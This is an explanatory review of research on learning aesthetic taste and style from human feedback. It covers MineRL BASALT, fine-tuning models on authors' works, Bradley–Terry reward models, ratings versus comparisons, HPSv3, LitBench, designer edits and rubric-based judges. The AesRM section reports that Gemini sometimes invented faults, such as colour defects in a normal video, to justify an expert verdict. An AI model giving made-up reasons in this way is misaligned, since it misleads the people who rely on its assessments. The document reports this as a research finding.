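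*Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that the first year's teams made little progress on the house. The winning team used imitation to teach its agent to walk to a suitable place, then relied on hand-written instructions for most of the rest. The second-placed team used inverse reinforcement learning on the recordings alone. The team also gave its agent a memory, which helped with the waterfall because the agent learned to stay nearby after pouring the water.

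The team in third place trained a reward model that picked the preferred clip more than 80% of the time, but using it did not visibly improve the agent. The team had run out of time to collect human judgements, so it used a rule instead, always ranking clips of human players above clips of the agent. A model can do well on such pairs by recognising human play, without learning anything about waterfalls.

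For 2022 the organisers provided a stronger starting point. They took VPT, an OpenAI model that could already move around Minecraft, and trained it further by behavioural cloning on the recordings, which ran to more than 600 hours. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, give the scores from 3,049 human comparisons:

| | Waterfall | House |
|---|---|---|
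| First human player | 1.94 | 2.28 |
| Second human player | 2.42 | 2.34 |
| GoUp, the winning team | 1.21 | 1.11 |
| Cloned VPT | −0.23 | −0.42 |
| Random actions | −1.29 | −1.16 |

Behavioral cloning beat random actions but performed far worse than the human players. GoUp's success with houses is little evidence of how well learning from examples works, because the team wrote fixed sequences of actions for building the pillars, walls and doors.

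The judges also answered more specific questions, which *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) analyses separately. GoUp's agent created waterfalls almost as reliably as the human players, but it chose worse locations and took worse pictures, which a count of waterfalls would not have shown.

The recordings contain little information about beauty. Their "success" label means that the player ended the recording deliberately instead of dying or running out of time, and 98% of the waterfall recordings have it. Training an agent to imitate them therefore gives a dull waterfall the same weight as a beautiful one.

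Memory was still a problem. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024) notes that the cloned VPT agent could see only a short stretch of recent images, which made it hard to carry out long plans.

*Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent result. Its system, Mirror, uses two models. The first, trained on recordings of people, generates a video of what a skilled player would do next. The second learns by playing and infers which keys would produce that video. After five hours of play, Mirror completed the waterfall task in 36% of attempts, or 45% when it also learned from the keys that human players had pressed. Human players completed it in 100% of attempts, and every other learned method in the comparison scored zero.

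None of the learned methods, including Mirror, ever completed the house, so the results don't show whether the agents had learned the village's style. GoUp's script completed it in 91% of attempts. The percentages for the AI systems are all multiples of one eleventh, and the benchmark specifies 11 test worlds, so the gap between 36% and 45% is probably a single waterfall. These figures also measure only whether tasks were completed, not how scenic the pictures were.

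### An author's style

Building a house in Minecraft takes thousands of correct actions in a row, so the failures there may reflect the difficulty of building more than the difficulty of learning a style. Language models could already write short passages, so it is easier to see what the examples add in writing.

For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes, to write passages of up to 450 words, each in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. The writers and three AI models received the same instructions: 20 excerpts from the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. The researchers also fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately on the complete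 works of each of 30 living authors.

The same 28 writers, along with 516 general readers with college degrees, then judged pairs of passages, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. No writer judged their own work. The table shows how often each group chose the AI passage. The figures for prompted models are approximations calculated from the published odds ratios.

| | Trained writers | General readers |
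|---|---|---|
| **Prompted models** | | |
| Closer to the author's style | 29% | 51% |
| Better written | 27% | 57% |
| **Fine-tuned model** | | |
| Closer to the author's style | 74% | 80% |
| Better written | 58% | 70% |

The trained writers clearly preferred the human passages to those from prompted models, but moderately preferred the AI passages once the models were fine-tuned. General readers already thought the prompted models wrote slightly better than the humans, though they barely agreed with one another about quality. A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), compares the reasons the two groups gave. General readers mostly mentioned flow and clarity, while the trained writers discussed narrative voice, imagery and the characters' inner lives.

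The prompted models' poor results may be outdated, because all three models are from 2024. But writers in *Fabula* (2026) had similar trouble with a later model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which failed when they asked for Brecht or Pinter and only partly succeeded with Beckett.

The experiment is good evidence that a model can learn a style from examples, but much weaker evidence that it learned a sense of quality. The fine-tuned model's advantage was larger for style than for quality, and part of the quality advantage may come from dropping bad habits such as clichés. A program for detecting AI text flagged 97% of the prompted passages and only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. In the comparisons made before fine-tuning, the trained writers tended to reject the passages that looked most machine-made, partly because of their clichés. A model fine-tuned on an author who never used clichés can stop using them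 without learning to tell a good sentence from a bad one.

The instructions also settled much of what makes a passage good, because they described the events of a real passage by the author, who had already chosen the scene and the order of events. The model had to supply the words. It did not copy them from the original passages, which the researchers had removed from its training data, and they found little overlap between its output and the authors' text.

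Style and quality are hard to separate in a 450-word passage, where much of what readers admire is rhythm and word choice. A model with a sense of quality should also be able to pick the stronger of two drafts by the same author, or write well in a style it had never trained on, but Chakrabarty and colleagues tested neither ability.

### One video and 350 ratings

Demonstrations and ratings can also be combined. Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) returned to the simulated hopping robot's backflip in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*. They wanted to teach the backflip from one video, which shows the movement but not how to move the robot's joints to produce it.

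A person watched clips from the video, each about 0.3 seconds long, beside the matching moments of the robot's attempt and rated their similarity from 1 to 5. A neural network learned to predict these ratings, and the robot trained with the predicted rating as its reward. After 350 ratings, the robot's best eight-second attempt contained two backflips. A robot trained on 350 pairwise comparisons did one. The test was small, with one reported result for each method, and Christiano and colleagues had used more than twice as many comparisons for their backflip.

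The video in that test showed another simulated robot of the same kind. Gandhi and colleagues then used a YouTube clip of a person doing a backflip. After 365 ratings, the robot learned a backflip from it too, despite having one leg and no arms. Training the network on the first video also helped with a new movement. After 55 more ratings, the robot scored 767 on a measure of hopping, compared with 433 for a robot whose network had no earlier training.

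The ratings were needed because the video alone could not establish what counts as the same movement in a very different body. But the raters judged only how closely the robot matched the person in the video, so if that person had landed clumsily, a robot that landed just as clumsily would have received the top rating. In contrast, someone comparing two attempts can prefer the more graceful one even if no video shows anything as good.

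### When to use demonstrations

Demonstrations are the right choice when good examples exist and the aim is to produce more work like them, as with an author's voice or a studio's established look. They can also show a system roughly what people want before it receives other kinds of feedback, so developers often use selected examples as one stage of training. They are a poor choice when people can recognise a good result but cannot produce one, or when the system is supposed to surpass its examples.

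Failures can be hard to notice because the results resemble the examples. The architect could test her system by asking for a newly built courtyard in the rain. If it keeps producing old stone and sunshine, it has copied features that happened to accompany what she admired. If it can change the age and the weather but she doesn't like the results, the examples probably did not convey what she liked about them.

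When testing an agent that acts over time, a developer should watch whole attempts, because drift shows up as competent early steps followed by increasingly strange ones. Some attempts should start from situations that the demonstrators never faced. If the system has inferred a reward, the developer should also check whether that reward reflects the demonstrators' weaknesses. For example, a system that learned from the amateur painter might give a low score to a portrait with beautifully painted hands.

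## Teaching by comparisons and ratings

Comparisons and ratings suit cases where demonstrations are inadequate, because people only have to judge results, not produce them. Developers must then turn those judgements into a reward.

### From choices to scores

Most reward models that learn from comparisons use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that each item has a hidden score, *r*, and that people usually choose the item with the higher score but make more exceptions when the scores are close:

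chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

This is the noisy-rationality formula from inverse reinforcement learning, applied to two options. Equal scores give each item a 50% chance of being chosen, and a gap of 3 gives the higher-scoring item a 95% chance.

The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from comparison results, as the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses. Suppose picture A beats picture B in 8 of 10 comparisons, and B beats C in 7 of 10. The gap between A and B is ln(8/2) = 1.39, and the gap between B and C is ln(7/3) = 0.85. Adding the gaps puts A 2.23 above C, so A should beat C about 90% of the time, even though nobody has compared the two.

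If people do compare A and C, and A wins only 60% of several hundred comparisons, no set of three scores fits the results. People may have noticed colour when comparing A with B, and composition when comparing B with C. They may also have different tastes. If ten people each have a fixed ranking of the three pictures, and eight prefer A to B and seven prefer B to C, the number who prefer A to C can be anything from five to ten. If fewer than five preferred A to C, at least one person would have circular preferences, preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

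Ten comparisons of A and C would be too few to test the prediction. Even if A's true win rate were 90%, A would win seven or fewer of the ten about 7% of the time, and the two gaps used to make the prediction are also rough estimates.

In a reward model, a neural network calculates the score from the picture itself. Each comparison contributes a loss, which training tries to reduce:

loss = −ln(chance that the model gave to the item the person chose)

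The loss is 0.11 if the model gave the winner a 90% chance, and 2.30 if it gave the winner a 10% chance. Training raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and both changes are much larger in the second case. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression, a standard statistical method, on differences between scores.

Only differences between scores count, so adding 100 points to the score of every picture made for the same request changes nothing. If annotators compared cats only with cats and cathedrals only with cathedrals, a picture of a cat that scores 9 is not necessarily better than a picture of a cathedral that scores 7.

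### Ratings or comparisons

Ratings seem more efficient than comparisons. A rating from 1 to 5 can carry more information than a choice between two pictures, and it places each picture on a scale. Rating 50 pictures takes only 50 judgments, while comparing every pair takes 1,225. But two people who find a picture equally beautiful may rate it differently, one giving it a 4 and the other a 3.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts, five for each of three kinds of Chinese painting, judge 150 works both by comparing them and by rating them. The experts judged overall quality and four narrower qualities such as brush technique. Their rankings agreed more closely when they came from comparisons, with a score of 0.795 versus 0.697 for ratings on a measure where 1 means identical rankings. The gap tended to be larger for more subjective qualities.

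The experts made 45,900 comparisons but only 3,750 ratings. However, Zhao and colleagues report that the advantage of comparisons remained when they used equal numbers of each. Part of this advantage may come from the coarse rating scale, since an expert who sorts 50 paintings into five grades has to leave many tied.

A single comparison usually takes less effort than a rating. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*, Minni, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked eight people to judge how well captions matched images, and comparisons were faster than ratings on average. They also cite an experiment by Bethi and colleagues in which comparing paintings took 60% less time than rating them. Even at that speed, the 612 comparisons that Zhao's experts made for each quality would take about five times as long as 50 ratings.

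Ratings can also go out of date. Gambashidze, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences*, trained a model to predict the ratings people had given to older AI-generated images. The model gave top ratings to most images from newer generators and could barely tell them apart. Their models trained on comparisons did better, but these were trained on a different dataset, so the type of judgement may not be the only reason.

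Comparisons have the opposite weakness, because they can identify the best of 50 paintings without showing whether any of them is good. Zhao and colleagues therefore used comparisons to set the order and fixed the scale with ratings the experts agreed on. They converted the comparisons into scores by two methods. The two sets of scores differed by an average of 0.16 on the five-point scale when the ratings served as fixed points, and by 0.28 when they did not.

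*Unlocking the Essence of Beauty* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAPO, a training method that also combines order and scale. RAPO trains a model to write a short critique of a photograph and give it a score. The model tries several answers for each photograph. One part of its reward is higher the closer its score is to the average human rating, and the other is higher when the score ranks the photograph correctly against others in the same batch. The table shows how well the scores matched human ratings on average across five collections of photographs, where 1 is a perfect match.

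| Reward used in training | Match in order | Match in score |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness only | 0.560 | 0.566 |
| Order only | 0.591 | 0.454 |
| Both | 0.610 | 0.630 |

Training on order alone ranked photographs well but gave them poorly calibrated scores. Training on both order and ratings improved both ranking and calibration. However, Liu and colleagues derived the order from the average ratings and did not ask anyone to compare photographs. Their result supports training on both kinds of target, but it doesn't show that developers should pay people for both comparisons and ratings.

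### HPSv3

HPSv3, the general reward model that came close to a personalised one at predicting individual users' choices, shows how much depends on the data. Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *HPSv3*, assembled 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. The images came from three main sources:

- They kept the written requests from an earlier dataset, HPDv2, and added pictures that newer generators had made for them.
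- They selected about 58,000 high-quality photographs from the internet, had an AI model describe each one, and gave the descriptions to image generators. Annotators could then compare real photographs with AI-generated pictures of the same subject.
- They collected about 332,000 images from the image generator Midjourney, along with the choices its users had made among them.

To select the photographs, they first had to train their own aesthetic predictor, because the existing open-source one strongly favoured oil paintings.

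Between 9 and 19 people judged each pair in the first two groups. To qualify, an annotator had to answer correctly on at least 16 of 20 test pairs, drawn from a set of 600 that 20 professional artists had judged. The instructions, printed in the supplement to *HPSv3*, asked annotators to weigh detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, then "choose the one you prefer". They also told annotators to ignore a picture's size and not to judge only by how well it matched the request. A high score therefore means people tend to prefer a picture as a response to a particular request, which is broader than finding it beautiful.

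Ma and colleagues dealt with uncertain labels partly by training only on annotated pairs where their measure of confidence in the winner reached 0.95. This removes careless answers, but also pairs on which people's tastes differ. Unconventional photographs tended to divide voters in the contest data behind the LAION predictor, so a filter like this may discard much of the evidence about unusual pictures.

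Second, HPSv3 predicts a mean score and a spread for each picture instead of a single number. To find the chance that one picture beats another, it averages the Bradley–Terry formula over the possible scores of both pictures. With no spread, a picture whose mean score is 2 points higher has an 88% chance of winning. If both scores have a standard deviation of 2, the chance falls to about 73%. A label that favors the lower-scoring picture then produces a smaller loss, so it distorts the model less.

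This second measure helped only a little. The table shows the percentage of pairs on which the model and people chose the same picture, with and without the spread.

| Test set | Single score | Score with spread |
|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 66.1 | 66.8 |
| Pick-a-Pic | 70.6 | 72.8 |
| HPDv3 (Ma and colleagues' own) | 76.3 | 76.9 |
| HPDv2 | 85.3 | 85.4 |

Network size and the choice of training data mattered far more. On HPDv3, a smaller network reached 66.3%, and the full-sized network reached 66.6% when trained on HPDv2 alone. But this test favours the final model, because its pairs come from the same collection as much of the training data.

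Developers can also keep contested pairs and train the model to predict how the votes split. If six people choose A and three choose B, the target is a 67% chance that a person prefers A. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses such labels from four datasets in which several people judged each pair.

### Stories from Reddit

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) uses existing votes from a Reddit forum where people write fiction in response to prompts and readers upvote what they like. It pairs stories written for the same prompt and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner.

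Upvotes also depend on things other than quality. An older story has had more time to collect votes, so Fein and colleagues used only pairs in which the winner was the newer story. The winner was longer in 65% of the remaining pairs, so they removed pairs until length did not predict the winner. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

These corrections had a large effect. A small model trained on more than a million pairs, with the time but not the length correction, levelled off at 70% accuracy on the test and strongly preferred longer stories. One trained on 395,000 pairs without the time correction levelled off at 65%. The best model trained on the corrected pairs reached 78%, compared with 73% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of ten general-purpose models that judged the stories without special training. All ten date from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may do better.

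The reward model's success on Reddit stories carried over only partly to AI-written ones. Fein and colleagues had AI models write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then used their reward model to pick the best and worst of each set. In a test, 46 readers chose the model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41%. Choosing between the extremes of 64 stories should be easy, so the result suggests that the model had learned much less about AI-written stories than its 78% on Reddit stories implies. The stories may also have been too similar for readers to have strong preferences.

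### One item at a time or both together

The models described so far score each item separately. A developer can instead train a model to compare two items and pick the better one. Fein and colleagues' model of this kind also reached 78% accuracy. Asking it to write out its reasoning before choosing reduced its accuracy to 72%.

Seeing both items can make judgements more consistent. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026), two AI judges agreed on which of two pieces of advice was better about 75% of the time when they scored each piece separately, and 88% when they compared the two directly. A model that sees both items can also represent circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, which separate scores cannot.

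Scoring items separately takes much less work than comparing them in pairs when the batch is large. Ranking 64 stories takes 64 scores, but comparing every pair takes 2,016 judgements. *Think Before You Score* (2026) warns that pairwise judgements can also contradict one another, which would give a generator conflicting rewards. Gambashidze and colleagues avoided most of the comparisons by comparing every picture with one randomly chosen picture, but a picture's score then depends partly on which one they chose.

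Separate scores also make better use of limited data if people's choices really do depend on a single score for each picture. Every comparison involving picture A then helps to estimate A's score. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) analyzes a simplified case with *K* items, where learning each pair separately makes the maximum likely error roughly √*K* times as large, or about ten times for 100 pictures. This compares theoretical limits, not measured errors, and real networks share some information between pairs. Still, a generator may exploit any error in its reward, so separate scores seem the safer default unless the data clearly show circular preferences.

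### How accurate a model can be

No model can predict every choice if people disagree. Suppose ten people judge each of three pairs, and the votes split 9–1, 7–3 and 5–5. A model that predicts the majority's choice, or either choice in a tie, matches 90%, 70% and 50% of the votes. The highest possible accuracy is therefore 70%.

To estimate this cap, a developer can have several people judge the same sample of pairs and average the share of votes that went to the majority. With few judges, this estimate is too high. For example, three people choosing at random will always produce a majority, with an average share of 75%, although the true cap is 50%. A second method predicts each person's choice from the majority vote of the others. This estimate tends to be too low, because a small group's majority may not match that of the wider population. The true cap should lie between the two estimates,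 and adding judges brings them closer together.

Sometimes the only available figure is *a*, the rate at which two people make the same choice. For choices without ties, this still limits the cap:

*a* ≤ cap ≤ (1 + √(2*a* − 1)) / 2

The lower limit applies if people are unanimous on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, and the upper limit applies if every pair is equally contested. The professional designers who compared phone screens agreed 62.4% of the time, so no single model could match a typical designer's choices more than about 75% of the time.

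A model can agree with people more often than people agree with one another, because it predicts what most people choose, while each person also has individual tastes. On the ImageReward test set, Gambashidze and colleagues report 67.4% for their best model and cite 65.3% for a single human. HPSv3 scores 66.8% on the same test and 85.4% on HPDv2. The lower score is better than it looks, because it is still above the figure for a single human, and people may have agreed more on HPDv2.

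Disagreement among voters doesn't explain all of a model's errors. Gambashidze and colleagues also tested their model on 5,139 pairs of newer images that had at least 20 votes each and the clearest majorities. It was right about 76% of the time, and disagreement can't account for most of its errors on these pairs. Reporting accuracy separately for clear and contested pairs shows how often a model errs even when voters largely agree.

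Even a model of one person's taste has limited accuracy, because people change their answers. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons of AI-written answers after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The rate was 74% when they had first rated one answer much better and 59% when they had rated it slightly better. By the same formula, a model could correctly predict at most between 68% and 80% of these people's individual choices, though the sample is small and the comparisons were of text, not pictures.

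Repeated comparisons, like repeated ratings, help separate noise from real differences in taste. Someone who changes their choice when a comparison is repeated may have had no settled preference, and *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) says the usual training method overlooks this possibility. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) found that different people's ratings of the same item often form separate clusters instead of scattering around an average. Developers lose little by discarding unstable answers, but they may need to know about stable disagreement.

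### What comparisons leave undetermined

Even an unlimited number of comparisons cannot fully determine a reward. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards would still be possible. Its results concern behaviour that unfolds over time and assume that the learner correctly models how people choose.

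People who sometimes make mistakes in comparisons reveal more than people who never do. If everyone always chose the better pot, a slightly better pot and a far better one would both win every comparison, so the results would show only the order. If people's mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, the slightly better pot might win 55% of the time and the far better one 99%, which shows how large each difference is.

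A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of ten finished pots, and Sun and Shen (2024) argue in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that a reward model needs only to rank things correctly. But Skalse and colleagues point out that order alone is not enough when outcomes are uncertain. For example, a potter might prefer a smooth pot to a plain one and a plain one to a cracked one, and have a new glaze that comes out smooth half the time and cracked the other half. Whether the glaze is worth the risk depends on how much better a smooth pot is than a plain one, and how much worse a cracked one is.

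How much of the reward remains undetermined also depends on what people compare. If they compare stretches of behaviour of any length, however short, unlimited choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model determine the reward for everything that can happen. If they see only complete attempts, the learner cannot tell when in an attempt the reward was earned. For example, a reward that gives a robot ten points for taking off into a backflip and one that gives it ten points for landing may give every completed flip the same total. This ambiguity does not change which behaviour is best in the environment where people made their judgements.

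Neither kind of comparison can reveal the value of events that could not happen during training. If a robot learned in a simulator where the floor was never wet, any reward for slipping would be consistent with people's choices there.

Demonstrations can reveal even less about what a person values. Watching the potter use the glaze shows only how much she values its results on average. In another kiln, where the glaze always cracks, the reward learned from watching her could be almost anything. Asking her to compare a smooth pot with a cracked one would resolve this uncertainty, which is a strong reason to add comparisons to demonstrations when conditions may change.

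### What the model cannot see

A reward model can also fail because its input leaves out something people used in their judgements. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Preference Transformer* by teaching the simulated hopping robot to do a double backflip.

The usual reward model for behaviour scores each moment using only the robot's posture and speed at that moment, then adds up the scores. A robot that is upside down for the second time can have the same posture and speed as one that is upside down for the first, so the model has to give both the same score. It therefore cannot count rotations, and a robot trained with such a reward failed to learn the double backflip.

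Kim and colleagues' model takes the preceding moments into account and learns how much weight to give each moment. With 300 human comparisons, the robot learned to rotate twice in one jump. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, as Christiano and colleagues had for the single backflip.

A model can receive information about earlier moments and still make poor use of it. On a set of simulated maze tasks, Kim and colleagues' model led to an average score of 49, compared with 24 for an older type of network that also received earlier moments and 20 for a model that received only single moments.

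The same problem can affect pictures. Ma and colleagues shrank every image used to train HPSv3 to fit within 448 by 448 pixels, which may have removed the fine brushwork or film grain that made an annotator choose one picture over another. A developer can check for such gaps by showing people exactly what the model receives, such as the shrunken picture or a single frame of the flip. If their choices change, the model's input lacks something they care about, and collecting more comparisons will not add it.

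## Teaching by critique, correction and stated reasons

A comparison shows that someone prefers one concert poster to another, but not whether the reason was the lettering, the colours or the photograph. A reward model has to infer the reason from many such choices, and it may infer the wrong one. People can also rate separate qualities, point to a fault, correct it, list what they look for, or talk about their reasons. Developers then have to turn this feedback into a form they can train a model on.

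| Feedback | What a designer might give | How it becomes a training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Separate marks | Colour 4, layout 2 | A model learns to predict each mark, then combines them into one score |
| Located fault | A box around the title and the words "too cramped" | An AI model changes that part, and the new poster counts as better than the old one |
| Direct edit | A copy with the title moved | The edited poster counts as better than the original |
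| Rubric | A list of criteria, such as a legible title | An AI model checks each criterion, and the results determine the reward |
| Conversation | Explanations and answers to questions | An AI model reads the conversation and judges new posters by it |

### Separate marks

A reward model that predicts separate qualities can do worse than one that predicts a single overall rating. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* (Collins, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reported this result for about 5,000 AI-generated pictures, though the researchers had expected the separate marks to help because they carry more information. Nine people had rated each picture from 1 to 4 for a purpose such as a phone background or a T-shirt. One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. Others first predicted up to 12 qualities, such as whether the picture was distorted or contained the requested objects, and then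 combined them in a weighted sum. The direct model was better at predicting the ratings of new pictures.

An AI model supplied the separate marks, so its mistakes may explain part of the result. The gap also disappeared in a second test, where people compared pictures favoured by the two kinds of reward model. People preferred each kind's pictures in about a quarter of the votes and were unsure in the other half.

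Collins and colleagues then replaced the human ratings with an artificial rule that labelled a picture good or bad based on whether it was photorealistic, visually compelling and chaotic. This time, a model trained on marks for those three qualities beat one trained only on the final label. Adding marks for more qualities made little difference, but a model trained only on marks for other qualities did far worse. Separate marks therefore help when developers know which qualities matter, but developers usually don't know this for beauty.

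The marks also take longer to give. People spent an average of 186 seconds comparing two pictures on all eight qualities, against 53 seconds making one overall choice.

### Designers who rank, comment, sketch and edit

Designers can respond to whatever is wrong with a particular piece of work instead of choosing the qualities in advance. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback*, Wu, Swearngin and colleagues (2025) asked 21 designers at Apple to do this with AI-generated web pages. Each designer spent ten and a half minutes on each of four tasks: picking the better of two pages, writing comments, drawing boxes on a page and commenting on each one (which the study calls sketching), and editing a page in design software.

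When a designer edits a page, the original and edited versions form a training pair. For comments and sketches, an AI model rewrote the page's code to follow the designer's advice, and the team counted the new page as better. Six of the researchers then checked a sample of the pairs without knowing which page had been counted as better.

| Feedback | Number collected | How often researchers agreed on the better page |
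|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Sketches | 181 | 63.6% |
| Edits | 64 | 76.1% |

When the AI model rewrote a page after comments, the researchers still preferred the original about 43% of the time, although the training data labelled it as worse. Comments tended to be general, such as a complaint about poor "information hierarchy", so the model may not have known what to change. It has much less to work out when given a box with "make this text larger" beside it.

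The percentages reflect how easy the pairs were to judge as well as how good the feedback was. Designers who ranked pages were often choosing between two of similar quality, because an automatic filter had already removed the worst ones. An edited page only has to be better than its own original. The figure for ranking therefore does not show that designers ranked carelessly.

Edits also avoid some disagreements. Suppose a checkout page makes the total cost hard to find. One designer puts the total in a bright colour, and another gives it its own space. If they were asked to rank the two solutions, they might disagree, and their answers would cancel out. Both edits, however, are evidence that the original page was worse. The drawback is that neither edit shows which solution is better, and a reward model has to distinguish between such solutions once the generator stops making the obvious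 mistake.

Wu and colleagues trained a reward model on each type of feedback and used each model to train a page generator. In 405 blind comparisons, the generators trained on sketches and on edits beat the original generator, and sketches did best. Comments and rankings brought no improvement, and the generator trained on rankings came last, although it had almost six times as many examples as the one trained on sketches. The sketch-based reward model also improved two other generators, one of which beat GPT-5, a leading model at the time.

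These results are encouraging, but the judges were the same six researchers, and each pair of generators was compared only about 27 times. The reward models also started from an existing scorer of page design and kept training partly on its labels, so the 181 sketches refined a model that could already score designs.

### What edits teach about writing

An editor who cuts a cliché shows what was wrong with a sentence without having to explain it. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used 1,282 AI-written paragraphs edited by trained writers, each with a quality score from 1 to 10 before and after editing. They trained a reward model on 1,000 of these to pick the edited version and predict the scores.

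They tested it on 4,729 pairs of texts from five collections. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each model picked the same text as the human judges. It includes Pangram, which detects AI-written text and was not trained to judge quality, and two versions of a larger model, Llama 3.1. One of the two was also trained on written reasons.

| Pairs | Reward model | Pangram | Llama | Llama with reasons |
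|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI text against human text | 99.8 | 100.0 | 88.1 | 100.0 |
| Long stories, AI and human | 80.6 | 72.6 | 45.1 | 80.5 |
| AI paragraphs, some edited | 72.6 | 56.5 | 71.7 | 74.9 |
| Human text against human text | 67.3 | 47.3 | 35.6 | 43.0 |
| AI answers judged by the public | 51.0 | 48.4 | 47.7 | 52.8 |
| Average of the five | 74.3 | 65.0 | 57.6 | 70.2 |

The 74.3% average overstates how well the reward model judges writing. Editors remove the habits of AI prose, so a model can do well on edited pairs by learning to recognise those habits. That would also explain its nearly perfect score on the first row, where Pangram did just as well. The human pairs are a better test because neither text comes from an AI. The reward model's 67.3% there shows that it learned more than how to recognise AI prose, though GPT-4o reached the same figure with five examples. Pairing a good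 AI passage with a poor human one would test whether the model favours good writing or human writing when the two conflict.

Reasons raised Llama's average by 12.6 points, but more than half of that gain came from the long stories, the smallest collection, with 144 pairs. Llama still did worse than chance on human pairs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not the editors, wrote the reasons, following a few examples from two professional writers.

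The reward model was more convincing as a way to choose between drafts. Chakrabarty and colleagues had AI models write 100 first drafts and 20 edited versions of each, then asked nine professional writers to rank the first draft, a random edit and the edit with the highest reward. The highest-reward edit had the best average rank, 1.58, against 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the first draft. An individual writer preferred the higher-scoring of two texts only 55% of the time when their scores were within half a point of each other, but 80% of the time when the gap exceeded three points.

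### Fifteen criteria for video

A rubric sets out the reasons for a judgment before anyone sees the work. *AesRM* (Han, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduced a rubric for video with 15 criteria, covering colour and light, physical realism and sharpness, and camera work. Experts, several from Chinese art academies, used it to pick the best and worst of four AI-generated videos for each of about 20,000 requests, and gave a brief reason for each choice.

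An AI model must be able to recognize a quality before it can judge it. The model that Han and colleagues started from could identify the type of shot composition in only about 20% of images. They therefore taught it basic concepts such as exposure and saturation first, which raised the accuracy of its final verdicts by about two percentage points.

They then trained two versions, one that gives a verdict directly on the three groups of criteria and one that first writes an assessment of all 15. To produce example assessments, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the experts' verdicts and brief reasons and asked it to fill in the rest. Gemini sometimes invented faults to justify a verdict, such as severe colour defects in a normal video. The researchers reduced this by sampling several assessments of each pair and keeping the parts that agreed with one another and together matched the expert's verdict.

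| | Direct verdict | All 15 criteria first |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Agreement with experts, before lessons in basic concepts and better reasons | 66.6% | 65.5% |
| Agreement with general viewers, GenAI-Bench | 67.4% | 68.9% |
| Agreement with general viewers, VideoDPO | 58.5% | 57.6% |
| Verdict changed when the videos swapped places | 16.4% | 21.1% |

Going through the criteria made little difference to accuracy. The half-point lead in the first row amounts to about 14 of the 2,500 test pairs, and the deficit in the second row to about 28. The itemised judge was also less consistent when the two videos swapped places. In writing, the *LitBench* reward model for Reddit stories became less accurate when it had to write out its reasoning before choosing.

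The direct judge is an imperfect test of overall impressions, because its verdicts cover three groups of criteria and the experts had used the full rubric. *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down* offers a cleaner comparison in its picture task, where people gave one overall rating and the model that learned it directly did best. On present evidence, a developer who only wants accurate verdicts has little reason to collect itemised ones. Itemised verdicts are more useful to someone who has to fix the video, as long as the stated reasons are true.

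### What a rubric leaves out

A rubric contains only what someone has put into words. If Sibley was right that no list of plain features can guarantee beauty, even a very long rubric will miss some of it.

The itemised video judge did as well as the direct one, but that does not answer this objection. Gemini was given the experts' verdicts before it wrote the assessments, and training rewarded the judge when its marks for the criteria added up to its conclusion. If an expert preferred a video for a reason that the rubric does not mention, the judge could learn to give the video a higher mark for lighting instead, and so reach the right verdict with the wrong explanation.

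A better test would have the same people score posters on every criterion and also choose between them overall. If two posters get identical scores but nine out of ten people prefer the first, and still do a week later, the criteria have left something out. How often this happens would show how much of people's taste the rubric misses.

A rubric can also include too much. In *Code Aesthetics with Agentic Reward Feedback*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained models to write code for attractive web pages, using a reward with three parts. A program checked the code for basic errors. GPT-5 scored a screenshot of the page on its visual elements, its layout and how well it followed the request. GPT-4o then clicked on the page's features and counted how many responded correctly.

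The instructions for marking visual elements mention modern features such as lighting, transparency and gradients. These were fashionable in web design, but a page of black text on white can be beautiful without them. Training a generator on this rubric can reward it for adding gradients whether or not they suit the page.

Letting the AI judge see the page made a clear difference. In a second version of the training, the judge applied similar criteria to the code without seeing or using the page. The table shows the results for the smaller of the two models.

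| | Appearance score | Working interactions per page |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.1 | 0.62 |
| Judge reads only the code | 79.0 | 0.71 |
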